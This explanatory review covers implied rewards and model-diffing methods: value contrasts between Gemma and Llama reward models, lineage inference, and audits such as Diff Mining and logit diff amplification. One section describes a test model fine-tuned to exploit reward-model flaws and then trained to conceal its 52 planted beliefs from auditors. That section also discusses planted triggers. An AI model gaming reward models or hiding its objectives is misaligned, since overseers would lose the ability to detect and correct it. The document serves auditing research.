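With only ten reward models, other explanations are hard to exclude. Three of the four built on Gemma have 27 billion parameters, while the six built on Llama have 3 or 8 billion, so family and size largely coincide. Leaderboard position is another possible explanation. In the original study, base model family explained 27% of the variance in how similarly pairs of reward models ranked tokens. But when Christian, Kirk and colleagues added the models' positions on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, position had a coefficient of 0.69 and family one of 0.05. Gemma-based models held three of the top five places.

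### The same split in the language models

If reward models inherit the difference, it should already be present in the language models. Christian and colleagues computed the log-probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to each agency and communion noun as an answer to the 54 prompts. They could use only the 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. The language models showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts. It appeared in both the pretrained versions and the instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to act as assistants.

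This analysis ranks words within each model and does not compute a reward. The link to an implied reward takes one line of algebra. Write $\pi_G$ for Gemma, $\pi_L$ for Llama, $a$ for an agency word and $c$ for a communion word, and set $\beta = 1$. Then

$$\big[\log\pi_L(a) - \log\pi_L(c)\big] - \big[\log\pi_G(a) - \log\pi_G(c)\big] = r_{G\to L}(a) - r_{G\to L}(c)$$

If Llama favors the agency word over the communion word by more than Gemma does, the implied reward for turning Gemma into Llama is higher for the agency word. The median ranks only approximate this comparison because they discard the sizes of the differences.

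The results were highly statistically significant, but the tests treat the 54 prompts as separate observations, even though they are rewordings of two questions. The tests therefore show that the pattern is stable across rewordings, but not how often two arbitrary language models would differ this much.

The result for the pretrained models is the main evidence that the split predates assistant training, but it does not show how much of the final difference was already present in those models. Raw log ratios could be used to measure this, since they add along a chain of models. The log ratio between the two assistants equals the log ratio between the two pretrained models, plus the change from Llama's assistant training, minus the change from Gemma's. Christian and colleagues do not report this breakdown.

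### The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama

Next, Christian and colleagues asked which reward would turn the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B into the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. They ranked tokens by the mixture-weighted log ratio (MWLR), which keeps very improbable tokens from dominating the list. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens, at 0.504. A pair of asterisks, which opens bold text, scored lowest, at −0.506. "Love" was second lowest, at −0.386, followed by "Hope", "Life" and "Connection", all much closer to zero.

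The researchers repeated the comparison with the two larger Gemma 2 models. A positive score for a token means that Llama 3.2 3B is more likely than Gemma to begin its answer with that token.

| First token | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.504 | 0.830 | 1.294 |
| That | 0.295 | 0.205 | 0.322 |
| Un | 0.143 | 0.176 | 0.283 |
| Cur | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| Har | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.074 |
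| Love | −0.386 | −0.620 | −0.644 |
| Bold marker | −0.506 | −0.007 | −0.001 |

Different pairs of probabilities can produce the same score. A score of 0.504 fits both a rise from 1% under Gemma to 29% under Llama and a rise from 10% to about 51%. The implied reward for "Freedom" would be 3.4 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

Every column of the table uses the same Llama model, so only Gemma's probabilities can change the scores from one column to the next. Larger Gemma models must therefore give "Freedom" less probability and "Love" more. A score of 1.294 also means that Llama 3.2 3B must be at least ten times as likely as Gemma 2 27B to open with "Freedom".

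The bold marker complicates the comparison with the smallest Gemma. If Gemma 2 2B often writes its answer in bold, the asterisks come first and the word comes later. Some of those answers may be "Love", but the search misses them because it covers only the first token. The larger Gemma models hardly ever open with the marker more often than Llama does, so part of the change in the score for "Love" between the 2B and 9B models could come from formatting.

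Christian and colleagues suggest that the contrast between agency and communion may be among the largest differences between the two models, but their evidence is narrower than that. A question about the greatest thing ever invites abstract nouns with positive meanings, so value words of some kind were likely to appear at the ends of the list. It is more informative that these particular value words appeared, and that separate analyses with fixed word lists had already shown the same contrast.

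### Word fragments and missing words

Several tokens near the top of the list are pieces of words, probably "Harmony" ("Har"), "Curiosity" ("Cur"), "Liberty" ("Lib") and "Wisdom" ("Wis"). "Un" could begin "Unity", "Understanding" or "Unconditional love". "That" looks like the start of a full sentence, perhaps a remark about how hard the question is. Some of the likely completions do not fit the agency theme. "Friend", which may begin "Friendship", also ranked in Llama's top ten.

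Fragments can also make the models appear to differ when they agree. The two models divide text into tokens differently, and Christian and colleagues could compare only the tokens in both vocabularies, about a third of Gemma's and two thirds of Llama's. Suppose that both models answer "Harmony" 2% of the time, but Gemma has a single token for the word while Llama writes "Har" and then the rest. The shared list omits Gemma's token but includes "Har", which has a probability of 2% under Llama and perhaps 1 in 20,000 under Gemma. This gives "Har" an MWLR of 0.060, the same as its actual score in the comparison with Gemma 2 2B, even though the models in this example agree completely.

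The identity behind implied rewards requires two models that can produce the same responses. Gemma and Llama can both spell out any ordinary text, but neither can produce tokens that only the other has. A stricter comparison would therefore score each word as a complete answer, by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens and of the marker that ends the response, using each model's own tokenization. This would treat "Harmony" the same way in both models and distinguish "Free" from "Freedom". It would take more computation than reading one list of next-token probabilities, but not much more for a few hundred words.

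"Freedom" and "Love" are whole tokens in both vocabularies, so the main finding does not depend on guesses about word fragments. It is less clear what the finding shows about the models' values, because a one-word answer forces a choice that a longer answer could avoid and may reflect which words usually follow such a question in the training text. Christian and colleagues do not test whether Llama gives more individualistic advice than Gemma, or whether it favors liberty over relationships when a user's problem involves both. They note that short answers limit which questions the method can study.

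### Larger models, larger gap

The comparison pairs every instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, with every instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, from 1 to 70 billion. In all 21 pairings, "Freedom" had a higher MWLR than "Love", and "Love" was one of the two lowest tokens. "Freedom" was among the highest tokens in 17 of them. The gap between the two words grew with the size of the Gemma model for every Llama model. With one exception, it also grew with the size of the Llama model for every Gemma model.

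These 21 results come from only ten language models and one question, so they are far from independent. But they make it unlikely that the first result was an accident of two small models.

It is less clear that larger models disagree more about values. MWLR weights each log ratio by probability, so it can grow because a model gives its top answer more often. For example, suppose a small Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and "Freedom" 40%, while a small Llama does the reverse. The difference between the two words' MWLR scores is 0.41. If the larger models give the same top answers 90% of the time, the difference becomes 2.2. The larger models are more confident, but each ranks the two answers in the same order as its smaller relative. Christian and colleagues do not separate confidence from disagreement.

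### Training reward models from different starting points

An implied reward compares two existing language models. It can't show that a reward model built from one of them will inherit the difference, because a reward model goes through further training and gives scores instead of probabilities. Christian and colleagues tested this directly by training their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference data, training settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both.

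One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 preference pairs. The researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the exhaustive search on it. The gap between the Gemma and Llama versions was widest at the first saved copy, narrowed over the first four, and then held steady above zero for the rest of training. As expected, the Gemma version's score for "choice" rose and its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell, while the Llama version's scores for "marriages" and "families" rose and its scores for "accuracy" and "decision" fell.

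The researchers also trained on subsets of a larger collection, Unified Feedback, containing 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. The source of the data made little difference, but more data reduced the gap. They estimate that mitigating the difference between Gemma and Llama takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

Two further results suggest that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. First, reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 pairs still had a large gap. But these models also keep the language model's original output layer, and their training includes a term that preserves the ability to generate text. Either could help preserve the original preferences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more data.

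A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, favored communion words even more than the Gemma version did. On the Skywork data, its gap with Llama did not narrow and may have widened, and a gap remained even with 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. Averages over a word list can hide odd results among the highest-scoring answers. By the end of training on Skywork, the highest-scoring answer to the question about the greatest thing was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word from legal disclaimers. Explicit reward models, too, can give high scores to tokens that no assistant would offer as an answer.

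These experiments varied only the starting model, which makes them stronger evidence of cause than the comparison of ten existing reward models. They show that the choice of starting model matters, but they don't establish that pretraining text is the reason, because the starting models also differ in architecture, size, vocabulary and assistant training. Christian and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, so the figure of 100,000 pairs is uncertain.

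They also don't check whether the implied reward predicts the reward models' scores word by word. A direct test would correlate each token's log ratio between the two language models with the difference in its scores between the two trained reward models. For now, the connection is that the implied reward and the reward models both favor agency words on the Llama side and communion words on the Gemma side.

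### What happens when assistants learn from the same reward

An inherited bias in a reward model matters because developers use reward models to train assistants. The formula for the optimal policy shows how the biases combine. Suppose that a developer trains Gemma with reward $r_G$ and Llama with reward $r_L$, using the same $\beta$ for both. At the optimum,

$$\log\frac{\pi_L^*(y|x)}{\pi_G^*(y|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_L(y|x)}{\pi_G(y|x)} + \frac{r_L(x,y) - r_G(x,y)}{\beta} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

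If each reward model is biased in the same direction as the language model it came from, the second term adds to the existing difference. Using one reward for both models removes the second term, so the implied reward between the finished assistants is the same as between the starting models, apart from the constant.

For example, suppose Gemma answers "Love" 80% of the time and "Freedom" 20%, while Llama answers "Love" 30% of the time and "Freedom" 70%. A shared reward that triples the odds of "Love" changes Gemma's probabilities to 92% and 8% and Llama's to 56% and 44%. Both models now answer "Love" more often, but Llama's odds of answering "Freedom" are still 9.3 times Gemma's. A much stronger shared reward would make both models answer "Love" almost every time, so their behavior would look alike even though the ratio of their odds had not changed.

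Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a related test in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two sets of preference data and two methods, DPO and PPO, for eight combinations in all. The models then decided what someone should say about, for instance, a friend's bad cake. The researchers applied a psychological model of polite speech to these choices to estimate how much weight each language model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to have the right balance of the two. They did not test Gemma or compare log-probabilities.

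Qwen gave more weight than Llama to being informative and less to appearances, with both datasets and both methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the two models' overall profiles did not converge. But training on UltraFeedback, a dataset that emphasizes following instructions and telling the truth, raised the weight both models gave to being informative.

The models did converge on one measure: under PPO, they all ended up projecting a similar balance between information and kindness. Murthy and colleagues attribute the lasting differences to the base model and its pretraining data. But both starting models had already been through assistant training at their own companies, so the experiment can't separate the influence of pretraining from that of the earlier assistant training.

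Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used internal activations rather than output probabilities to find differences between model families. They trained a crosscoder on the activations of two models. It breaks the activations down into features, which are directions that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts, and separates the features both models share from those exclusive to one. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Llama feature made Llama assert American superiority, but applying it to Qwen had almost no effect.

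The evidence is strongest for the Qwen feature, which appeared in every training run of the crosscoder, while the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four of five. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find ideological features because of earlier research, and they caution that most features exclusive to one model do not reflect meaningful differences in behavior. They make no claim about where the features came from. They did not study Gemma, so their results support the general idea that model families differ in values but not the specific contrast between "Freedom" and "Love".

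### Measuring the distance between models

The implied reward from Gemma to Llama covers every difference between them, and a preference for agency words is a small part of it. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) measures overall differences between 1,018 models by comparing the log-probabilities they assign to 10,000 ordinary texts of about 970 bytes each, drawn from the Pile, a large public text collection. It treats each model's 10,000 log-probabilities as coordinates and subtracts the model's average from each one. The squared distance between two models, divided by the number of texts, is then approximately twice the KL divergence between them.

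The paper does not mention rewards, but its distance is a statistic of the implied reward. Let $\Delta(x) = \log p_2(x) - \log p_1(x)$ for a text $x$, which is the implied reward with $\beta = 1$. Averaged over texts from the first model, $e^{\Delta}$ equals 1, because the second model's probabilities must sum to one. If $\Delta$ is small, expanding the exponential gives

$$1 = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\Delta}\big] \approx 1 + \mathbb{E}[\Delta] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\big], \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,p_2) = -\mathbb{E}[\Delta] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

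The last step ignores the square of the average log ratio, which is even smaller. In the earlier example with Love, Freedom and Money, the KL divergence from the reference model to the tuned model is 0.196, and half the variance of the log ratios is 0.181.

In practice, the map uses the same 10,000 texts for every model instead of generating new ones for each pair. This keeps the computation manageable because each model processes the texts only once, but it assumes that every model is close to the distribution that produced them. Real models are often too far apart for the expansion above. Even among the ten nearest neighbors of Llama 3 8B, one has a divergence of 222 per text (in natural-log units), which corresponds to log ratios with a standard deviation of about 21. The formula holds at any distance if the log ratios follow a bell curve, but real ones need not.

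In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) checked the approximation against KL divergences estimated from text the models generated. They used the probabilities of responses to prompts, the form implied rewards usually take. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.94 for eight models and 0.83 for 24. The map therefore orders pairs of models fairly well, though a rank correlation does not test whether the distances are the right size.

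Both maps group related models together. The 2025 map has clusters for Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, and nine of the ten nearest neighbors of Llama 3 8B have Llama 3 in their names. The nearest is practically identical to Llama 3 8B and appears to be a copy under another account. Oyama and colleagues found similar regions for Qwen, Mistral and Llama among 552 models, but warn that two-dimensional plots distort the distances.

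In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) used the same 10,000 texts to work out what counts as a large distance. They report the divergence in bits per byte, meaning the extra bits needed to encode each byte of one model's text using the other model's probabilities.

| Comparison | Typical divergence (bits per byte) |
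|---|---|
| Same small model and data, different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs across all model types | 2.2 |

The typical difference between random pairs across model types is more than five times as large as the change from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was the only change in the test with planted authority words.

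A large distance between models need not mean that they have different values. Rounding the weights to save memory moved models about as far as fine-tuning did. Models trained on the same data with the same design but different random seeds ended up close together, so chance in training is unlikely to be the main cause of the distances between families, although this result comes from models with only 410 million parameters.

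A model's nearest neighbors can also come from outside its own family. The ten nearest to CodeGemma 2B, Google's programming version of Gemma, are all programming models from outside the Gemma family, including DeepSeek Coder and StarCoder. Even the closest is 2.5 bits per byte away. Specialized training apparently moved CodeGemma so far that its position reflects its purpose more than its family.

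### Finding the parent of a model

Other methods build family trees from what models write. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes PhyloLM as treating each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's continuation as a variant of that gene, then computing a genetic distance between models. *LLM DNA* (2025) also builds a tree from differences in how models behave. Its tree generally matched the known history, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, even though the method didn't use release dates.

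A distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which came first. The log ratio changes sign when the models are swapped, and Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) use this in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* to find which model descends from the other. For each task in a known list, such as summarizing or translating, they take example answers and compute how much higher one model's average log-probability per token is than another's. This equals the implied reward with $\beta = 1$, divided by the number of tokens in each answer and averaged over the examples, though they do not call it a reward.

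The method looks for pairs of models that differ on only one task. If fine-tuning on translation turned a parent into its child, the ratio from parent to child should be clearly positive for translation and near zero for everything else. The ratios from a grandparent to its grandchild should be positive for two tasks, and the ratio from the child back to its parent should be negative for translation. To score a possible parent, the method takes the largest task ratio and subtracts either the second largest or the absolute value of the most negative one, whichever is greater. Ratios of 0.50, 0.03 and −0.02 give a score of 0.47, while 0.50, 0.40 and 0 give 0.10. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

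Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 small family trees they built from Llama and Qwen models. Given the root of each tree and the actual training examples, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with 62% for a method based on symmetric distances. With new examples of the same tasks, accuracy fell to 56% and 51%, respectively.

The drop came mainly from older training. With the original examples, 92% of the tasks a model's ancestors had learned still had a positive ratio relative to the root, but only 46% did with new examples. Much of what a model inherited in these experiments was therefore a closer fit to particular texts rather than a general improvement at the task. In the trees grown from Llama 3.1 8B, the method found the right parent only 23% of the time with new examples, while always guessing the root would have been right 33% of the time.

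## Finding hidden fine-tuning goals in unrelated text

To find a model's parent, Ogawa and colleagues needed example answers for every task that fine-tuning might have taught. An auditor looking for a hidden goal doesn't have those examples, but can use Diff Mining, a method from Kocher and colleagues. It compares a fine-tuned model with the original on ordinary web pages, counts how often fine-tuning boosts each token, and lists the words that became more likely. If the fine-tuning documents were about baking, "cake" tends to gain probability even on a page about something else.

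### From logits to implied rewards

A model turns its logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Write $\ell^v(x)$ for the logit of token $v$ after the text $x$, with B for the original model and FT for the fine-tuned one. Taking logarithms for each model and subtracting gives

$$\ell^v_{\text{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{B}}(x) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{FT}}(v|x)}{\pi_{\text{B}}(v|x)} + C(x), \qquad C(x) = \log\frac{\sum_w \exp \ell^w_{\text{FT}}(x)}{\sum_w \exp \ell^w_{\text{B}}(x)}$$

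The sums in $C(x)$ run over the whole vocabulary, so $C(x)$ is the same for every possible next token. Logit differences and implied rewards therefore rank the tokens in one context identically, whatever the value of $\beta$. Kocher and colleagues do not describe the differences as rewards. They point out that their main method uses only the order of the tokens, so it works equally well with log-probabilities, which some companies return with a model's answers.

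Adding a constant to all of a model's logits in a given context doesn't change its probabilities, so the size and even the sign of a logit difference can mislead when comparing contexts. A high score for "cake" partway through a web page may also partly reflect the sentences that the word could begin.

### Counting the boosted tokens

Diff Mining runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages, which gives 30,000 contexts. Neither model writes anything. In each context, the method finds the $K$ tokens whose logits rose most, with $K$ usually set to 100. It then counts the contexts in which each token made the top $K$:

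$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[v \in S^{(n,t)}\big]$$

Here $S^{(n,t)}$ is the set of the $K$ most boosted tokens at position $t$ of page $n$. The final list contains the $K$ tokens with the highest counts. Vocabularies often have 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, so a token chosen at random would be in the top 100 in only 0.05% to 0.1% of contexts. A token that appears there in 10% of contexts stands out.

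Kocher and colleagues varied these settings on a version of Qwen3 1.7B fine-tuned on a mix of ordinary text and false claims about baking. The method worked well with $K$ of at least 100, at least about 10 positions per page and at least a few hundred pages.

In one version of the baking model, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. The logit of "Applied", a less relevant token, rose in 20,179 contexts, by 0.67 on average. The constant $C(x)$ cancels when comparing two tokens in the same context, so the log-probability ratio of "cake" was 2.27 higher on average than that of "Applied". Fine-tuning typically multiplied the odds of "cake" against "Applied" by about 10.

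A change this consistent can still be invisible in what a model writes. If "cake" has a probability of one in a million on a page about football, making it 20 times more likely raises that to only one in 50,000, so a person reading samples would almost never see it.

The method can find a subject that the training data never mentions. One test model had acquired a preference for cats through training only on sequences of numbers. Its list included "kitten", "furry" and "cats", and "cats" was among the 100 most boosted tokens in 11.7% of contexts. Another model had learned to play a guessing game without saying the secret word, "smile". For that model, "selfies" and "photographers" each made the top 100 in 51.8% of contexts. The method also gave a recognizable result for a model not built as a test. Comparing Llama 70B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its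 R1 model brought up "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay".

### Separating several goals

A single list mixes together everything that fine-tuning changed. To separate the changes, Kocher and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), a standard way of finding topics in a collection of documents. They built a table $M$ with a row for each context and a column for each token. Each row contains the largest positive logit differences in that context and zeros everywhere else. NMF approximates the table as a product of two much smaller ones:

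$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, with a weight for every token, and each row of $W$ gives the strength of every topic in one context. None of the numbers can be negative, so the method builds each context by adding topics and cannot use one to cancel another.

NMF can separate the goals only if they appear to different degrees in different contexts. If half the contexts boost "cake" and "bakery" and the other half boost "code" and "script", NMF can find two topics. If every context boosts all four words equally, the rows are identical and a single topic explains them all.

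The researchers tested a model fine-tuned on two sets of false claims. One set was about baking and included the advice to use butter straight from the freezer. In the other, programmers routinely write "ignore below" comments to make reviewers skip messy code. The researchers asked for five topics.

| Topic | Examples of its tokens | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cake", "culinary", "Bakery", Chinese words for baking and cooking | Baking claims |
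| 2 | "Script", "Code", "Source", "Track", "guard" | Programming claims |
| 3 | "ANY", "ATERIAL", "PLICATION" | Headings in capital letters |
| 4 | "oration", "encing", "igation" | Lower-case word endings |
| 5 | Assorted words with the same spacing and capitalization | Formatting |

The first two topics match the two subjects, although "guard" probably comes from invented product names in the documents, such as "CodeGuard". The other three mostly reflect how text is written or divided into tokens. "Cake" also appears in topics 2, 3 and 4, so the topics aren't fully separated. This is one model with two very different subjects. An auditor also would not know in advance how many topics to ask for.

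NMF uses the sizes of the logit differences as well as their order, so the constant $C(x)$ can affect its results. Two models that give the same probabilities could produce different topics if their logits had different constants. Using log-probability ratios would remove this ambiguity and base the topics directly on the implied reward.

### Why the subject appears in unrelated text

The formula for the optimal policy gives no reason to expect "cake" to become more likely on a page about football. If every continuation of that page gets the same reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty leaves the model's predictions there unchanged, so every log-probability ratio on the page is zero.

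In practice, fine-tuning also changes predictions on unrelated text, because the same weights produce the predictions in every context. When all the training documents are about baking, a general shift toward baking improves the predictions on every one of them, and the training data contains no other text on which that shift would make predictions worse.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this explanation by removing the shift. The researchers first measured the average difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on web text. They then ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the original's. This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as expected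 if the shift is a form of overfitting. Gemma got worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing its activations along other directions did about as much harm, so this result is unclear.

A high implied reward for "cake" on a football page is a clue to what the training documents had in common, but it isn't evidence that anyone wanted the model to mention cake there.

### Hiding the goal among ordinary data

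The same researchers turned the activation differences into a method for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning, called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It averages the differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. It translates the averages into tokens using either the model's output layer (the "logit lens") or a technique called Patchscope, which inserts them into a prompt and records what the model predicts next. ADL also adds the averages to the model's activations while it writes, which pushes the text toward the subject of the fine-tuning.

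To measure how useful the ADL results were, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and let it send five prompts to the models. The agent identified at least the broad goal of 91% of the 33 fine-tuned models. An agent with 50 prompts but no ADL results did so for 39%. ADL also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned assistant with the pretrained model instead of the assistant it was fine-tuned from, so an auditor may not need access to that original assistant.

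The researchers tested how much ordinary text it takes to hide the subject from ADL by adding up to 80,000 pieces of web text to 40,000 documents containing false claims. Adding 4,000 pieces weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of the two, no agent averaged above 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means that it found only the rough topic. The added text also made the models learn the false claims less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, which may explain part of the drop.

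Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining and ADL on versions of Qwen3 1.7B fine-tuned on baking documents mixed with varying amounts of web text, from none to twice as much as the baking documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent given its list described the fine-tuning goal more accurately.

Their explanation is that Diff Mining can use changes among very improbable tokens, while ADL depends on a strong overall signal. A rough calculation shows why such changes could survive the mixing. Suppose fine-tuning makes "cake" 19 times more likely in ordinary text, from a probability of $10^{-6}$. Every other token loses a tiny fraction of its probability, which adds about 0.000018 to the loss per token, or 18 over a million tokens. In a baking document, the same shift could reduce the loss by as much as 2.9 each time "cake" appears. About six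 appearances would offset the loss added over a million ordinary tokens, so training on ordinary text creates little pressure to undo the change.

The comparison covered only one small model and one subject. It also used the logit-lens version of ADL, which the ADL researchers had found to be weaker than the Patchscope version, so Diff Mining's advantage over the best version of ADL may be smaller.

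Mixing in web text often boosted pornographic tokens in the lists too, perhaps because assistant training had suppressed them and the web text brought them back. Diff Mining finds unintended changes from training as well as intended ones.

### Fifty-two hidden beliefs

A harder test came from a model built to resist investigation. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a replica of a model that four human teams had earlier investigated. The original had learned to exploit flaws in reward models while hiding that it did so. Not all the teams discovered its objective, even after tens of hours of work.

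The copy is Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then trained further to hide them. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on web text and found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. The table gives the share of contexts in which each token was among the most boosted.

| Token | Share of contexts | Related belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
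| "AI" | 60.6% | The theme of all 52 |
| "Kotlin" | 14.9% | They penalize nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| "chocolate" | 12.5% | They prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| "aluminum" | 12.0% | They prefer answers that give the atomic number of any element mentioned |
| "atomic" | 11.5% | Same as above |
| "decimal" | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |
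| "Hindi" | 7.7% | They penalize English loanwords in Hindi answers |
| "population" | 7.7% | They prefer answers that give the population of any country mentioned |

The choice of text affected which beliefs appeared. With text in Spanish and other languages, the list contained many color words, such as "verde" and "violet", which match a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a color. With school math problems, "odds" and "probability" appeared, matching a belief that reward models prefer answers that also give probabilities as odds. "Centuries" was on the same list, at 8.5%, and could come from a belief that reward models prefer "the 20th century" to "the 1900s". Trying several kinds of text would help an auditor, since a subject may appear only where it is at least slightly plausible.

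The figure of a third may include chance matches, because the researchers already knew the beliefs when they matched them to tokens, and 52 beliefs on such varied subjects offer many chances for a match. They don't report how many matches a list from an unrelated model would produce. "Math" or "Tech" could easily be a coincidence, but it is much harder to dismiss a list with Kotlin, Scala, Perl, "atomic" and several metals in it, drawn from web pages chosen without regard to any of them. The useful tokens are also mixed with noise, including single digits, "for" and "with", some of which ranks as high as "Hindi".

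### From a topic word to a rule

The word "chocolate" gives an auditor a topic to investigate, but it doesn't reveal the model's belief about it. It could appear because the model had learned to recommend chocolate, to warn against it or to answer questions about its history. "JavaScript" was on the list because of a belief that reward models dislike semicolons in JavaScript code, but it might equally have been there if the model had believed that reward models like them.

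Some rules are easier to infer from individual words. "Atomic" next to the names of several elements suggests atomic numbers, and "decimal" is close to the full belief. Other rules have no characteristic word. For example, one of the 52 beliefs is that reward models prefer stories that introduce their characters in alphabetical order. Diff Mining might bring up "story" or a few names beginning with A, but neither would reveal the rule.

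The baking models have the same problem. One of their lists includes "Technique", "Professional", "Precision" and "Revolutionary", which reflect the inflated style of the synthetic documents. The list also includes "Frozen", but only someone who already knew about the false butter advice would see the connection. Generating text can recover more detail. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) recovered exact planted facts by sampling from an amplified version of the difference between two models.

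An auditor can treat the list as leads and test each one, for instance by asking both models for recipes and checking how often chocolate appears. But Anthropic's *AuditBench*, which introduces a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, warns that auditing agents may fail to turn a tool's evidence into correct hypotheses. Kocher and colleagues tested an agent on the baking models but not on the model with 52 beliefs, so we don't know how many of those beliefs an auditor would have worked out from the tokens alone.

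### Comparing samples or activations instead

Comparing what two models write can produce descriptions of their behavior directly, without access to probabilities. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. Their simplest method uses another language model to describe the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar descriptions and summarizes each group. They compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder, which extracts features much as a crosscoder does, but from the activations of a separate model as it reads the answers.

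The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the language model gave more general descriptions. When one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than another, the language model described the tables, while the autoencoder method picked out the vertical bars and hyphens used to draw them. Both methods found that a version of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. That description applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts, but on those prompts it identified the right model every time.

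Kempf and colleagues also looked for the places where two models' predictions differed most, measured by KL divergence, and found mainly formatting. They suggest that token-based methods may struggle to produce general descriptions, which fits the gap between finding the word "chocolate" and identifying the rule behind it. But the result doesn't fully apply to Diff Mining, because KL divergence weights each log ratio by probability and so gives little weight to the rare words that Diff Mining counts.

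A fixed set of prompts can miss behavior that occurs only in unusual situations. Google DeepMind built agents that write their own prompts, compare the two models' answers and test their guesses over up to ten rounds. In one comparison, the agents found that Gemini 3 Flash often named the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne", while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the names. When the researchers planted a behavior with a specific trigger, the agents were generally better at finding the behavior than its trigger. For subtle changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, agents that compared two models almost always did better than agents that saw only one.

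Both approaches failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never stated the assumption in the answers they collected. Google DeepMind's agents could ask about anything, but they also missed it. Both studies did find that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers. Google DeepMind blames the test model, because training had also changed it in ways that were easier to notice. Diff Mining could in principle detect that words such as "dress" had become more likely, even if they never appeared in an answer, but Kocher and colleagues do not report trying it on this model.

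One advantage of methods that compare activations is that researchers can strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the behavior changes, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with Llama and Qwen. Their crosscoder also works on models with different vocabularies, while Diff Mining currently requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. But the crosscoder's output takes more work to sort through, because one comparison can turn up thousands of features, according to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026).

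## Enlarging the difference to expose rare behaviour

Diff Mining can reveal that "cake" has become more likely, but not what the fine-tuned model would write about cake. A researcher can get whole answers by amplifying the change in the logits and generating text from the amplified model. A behavior that normally appears in one answer in 10,000 may then appear in one in 30.

In August 2025, Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath proposed this way of auditing models in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Researchers now usually call the method logit diff amplification (LDA).

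### The amplified model

At each step, a program runs the model from before training and the model from after training on the same text. It combines their logits for every possible next token:

$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

The program turns the result into probabilities, draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the amplification.

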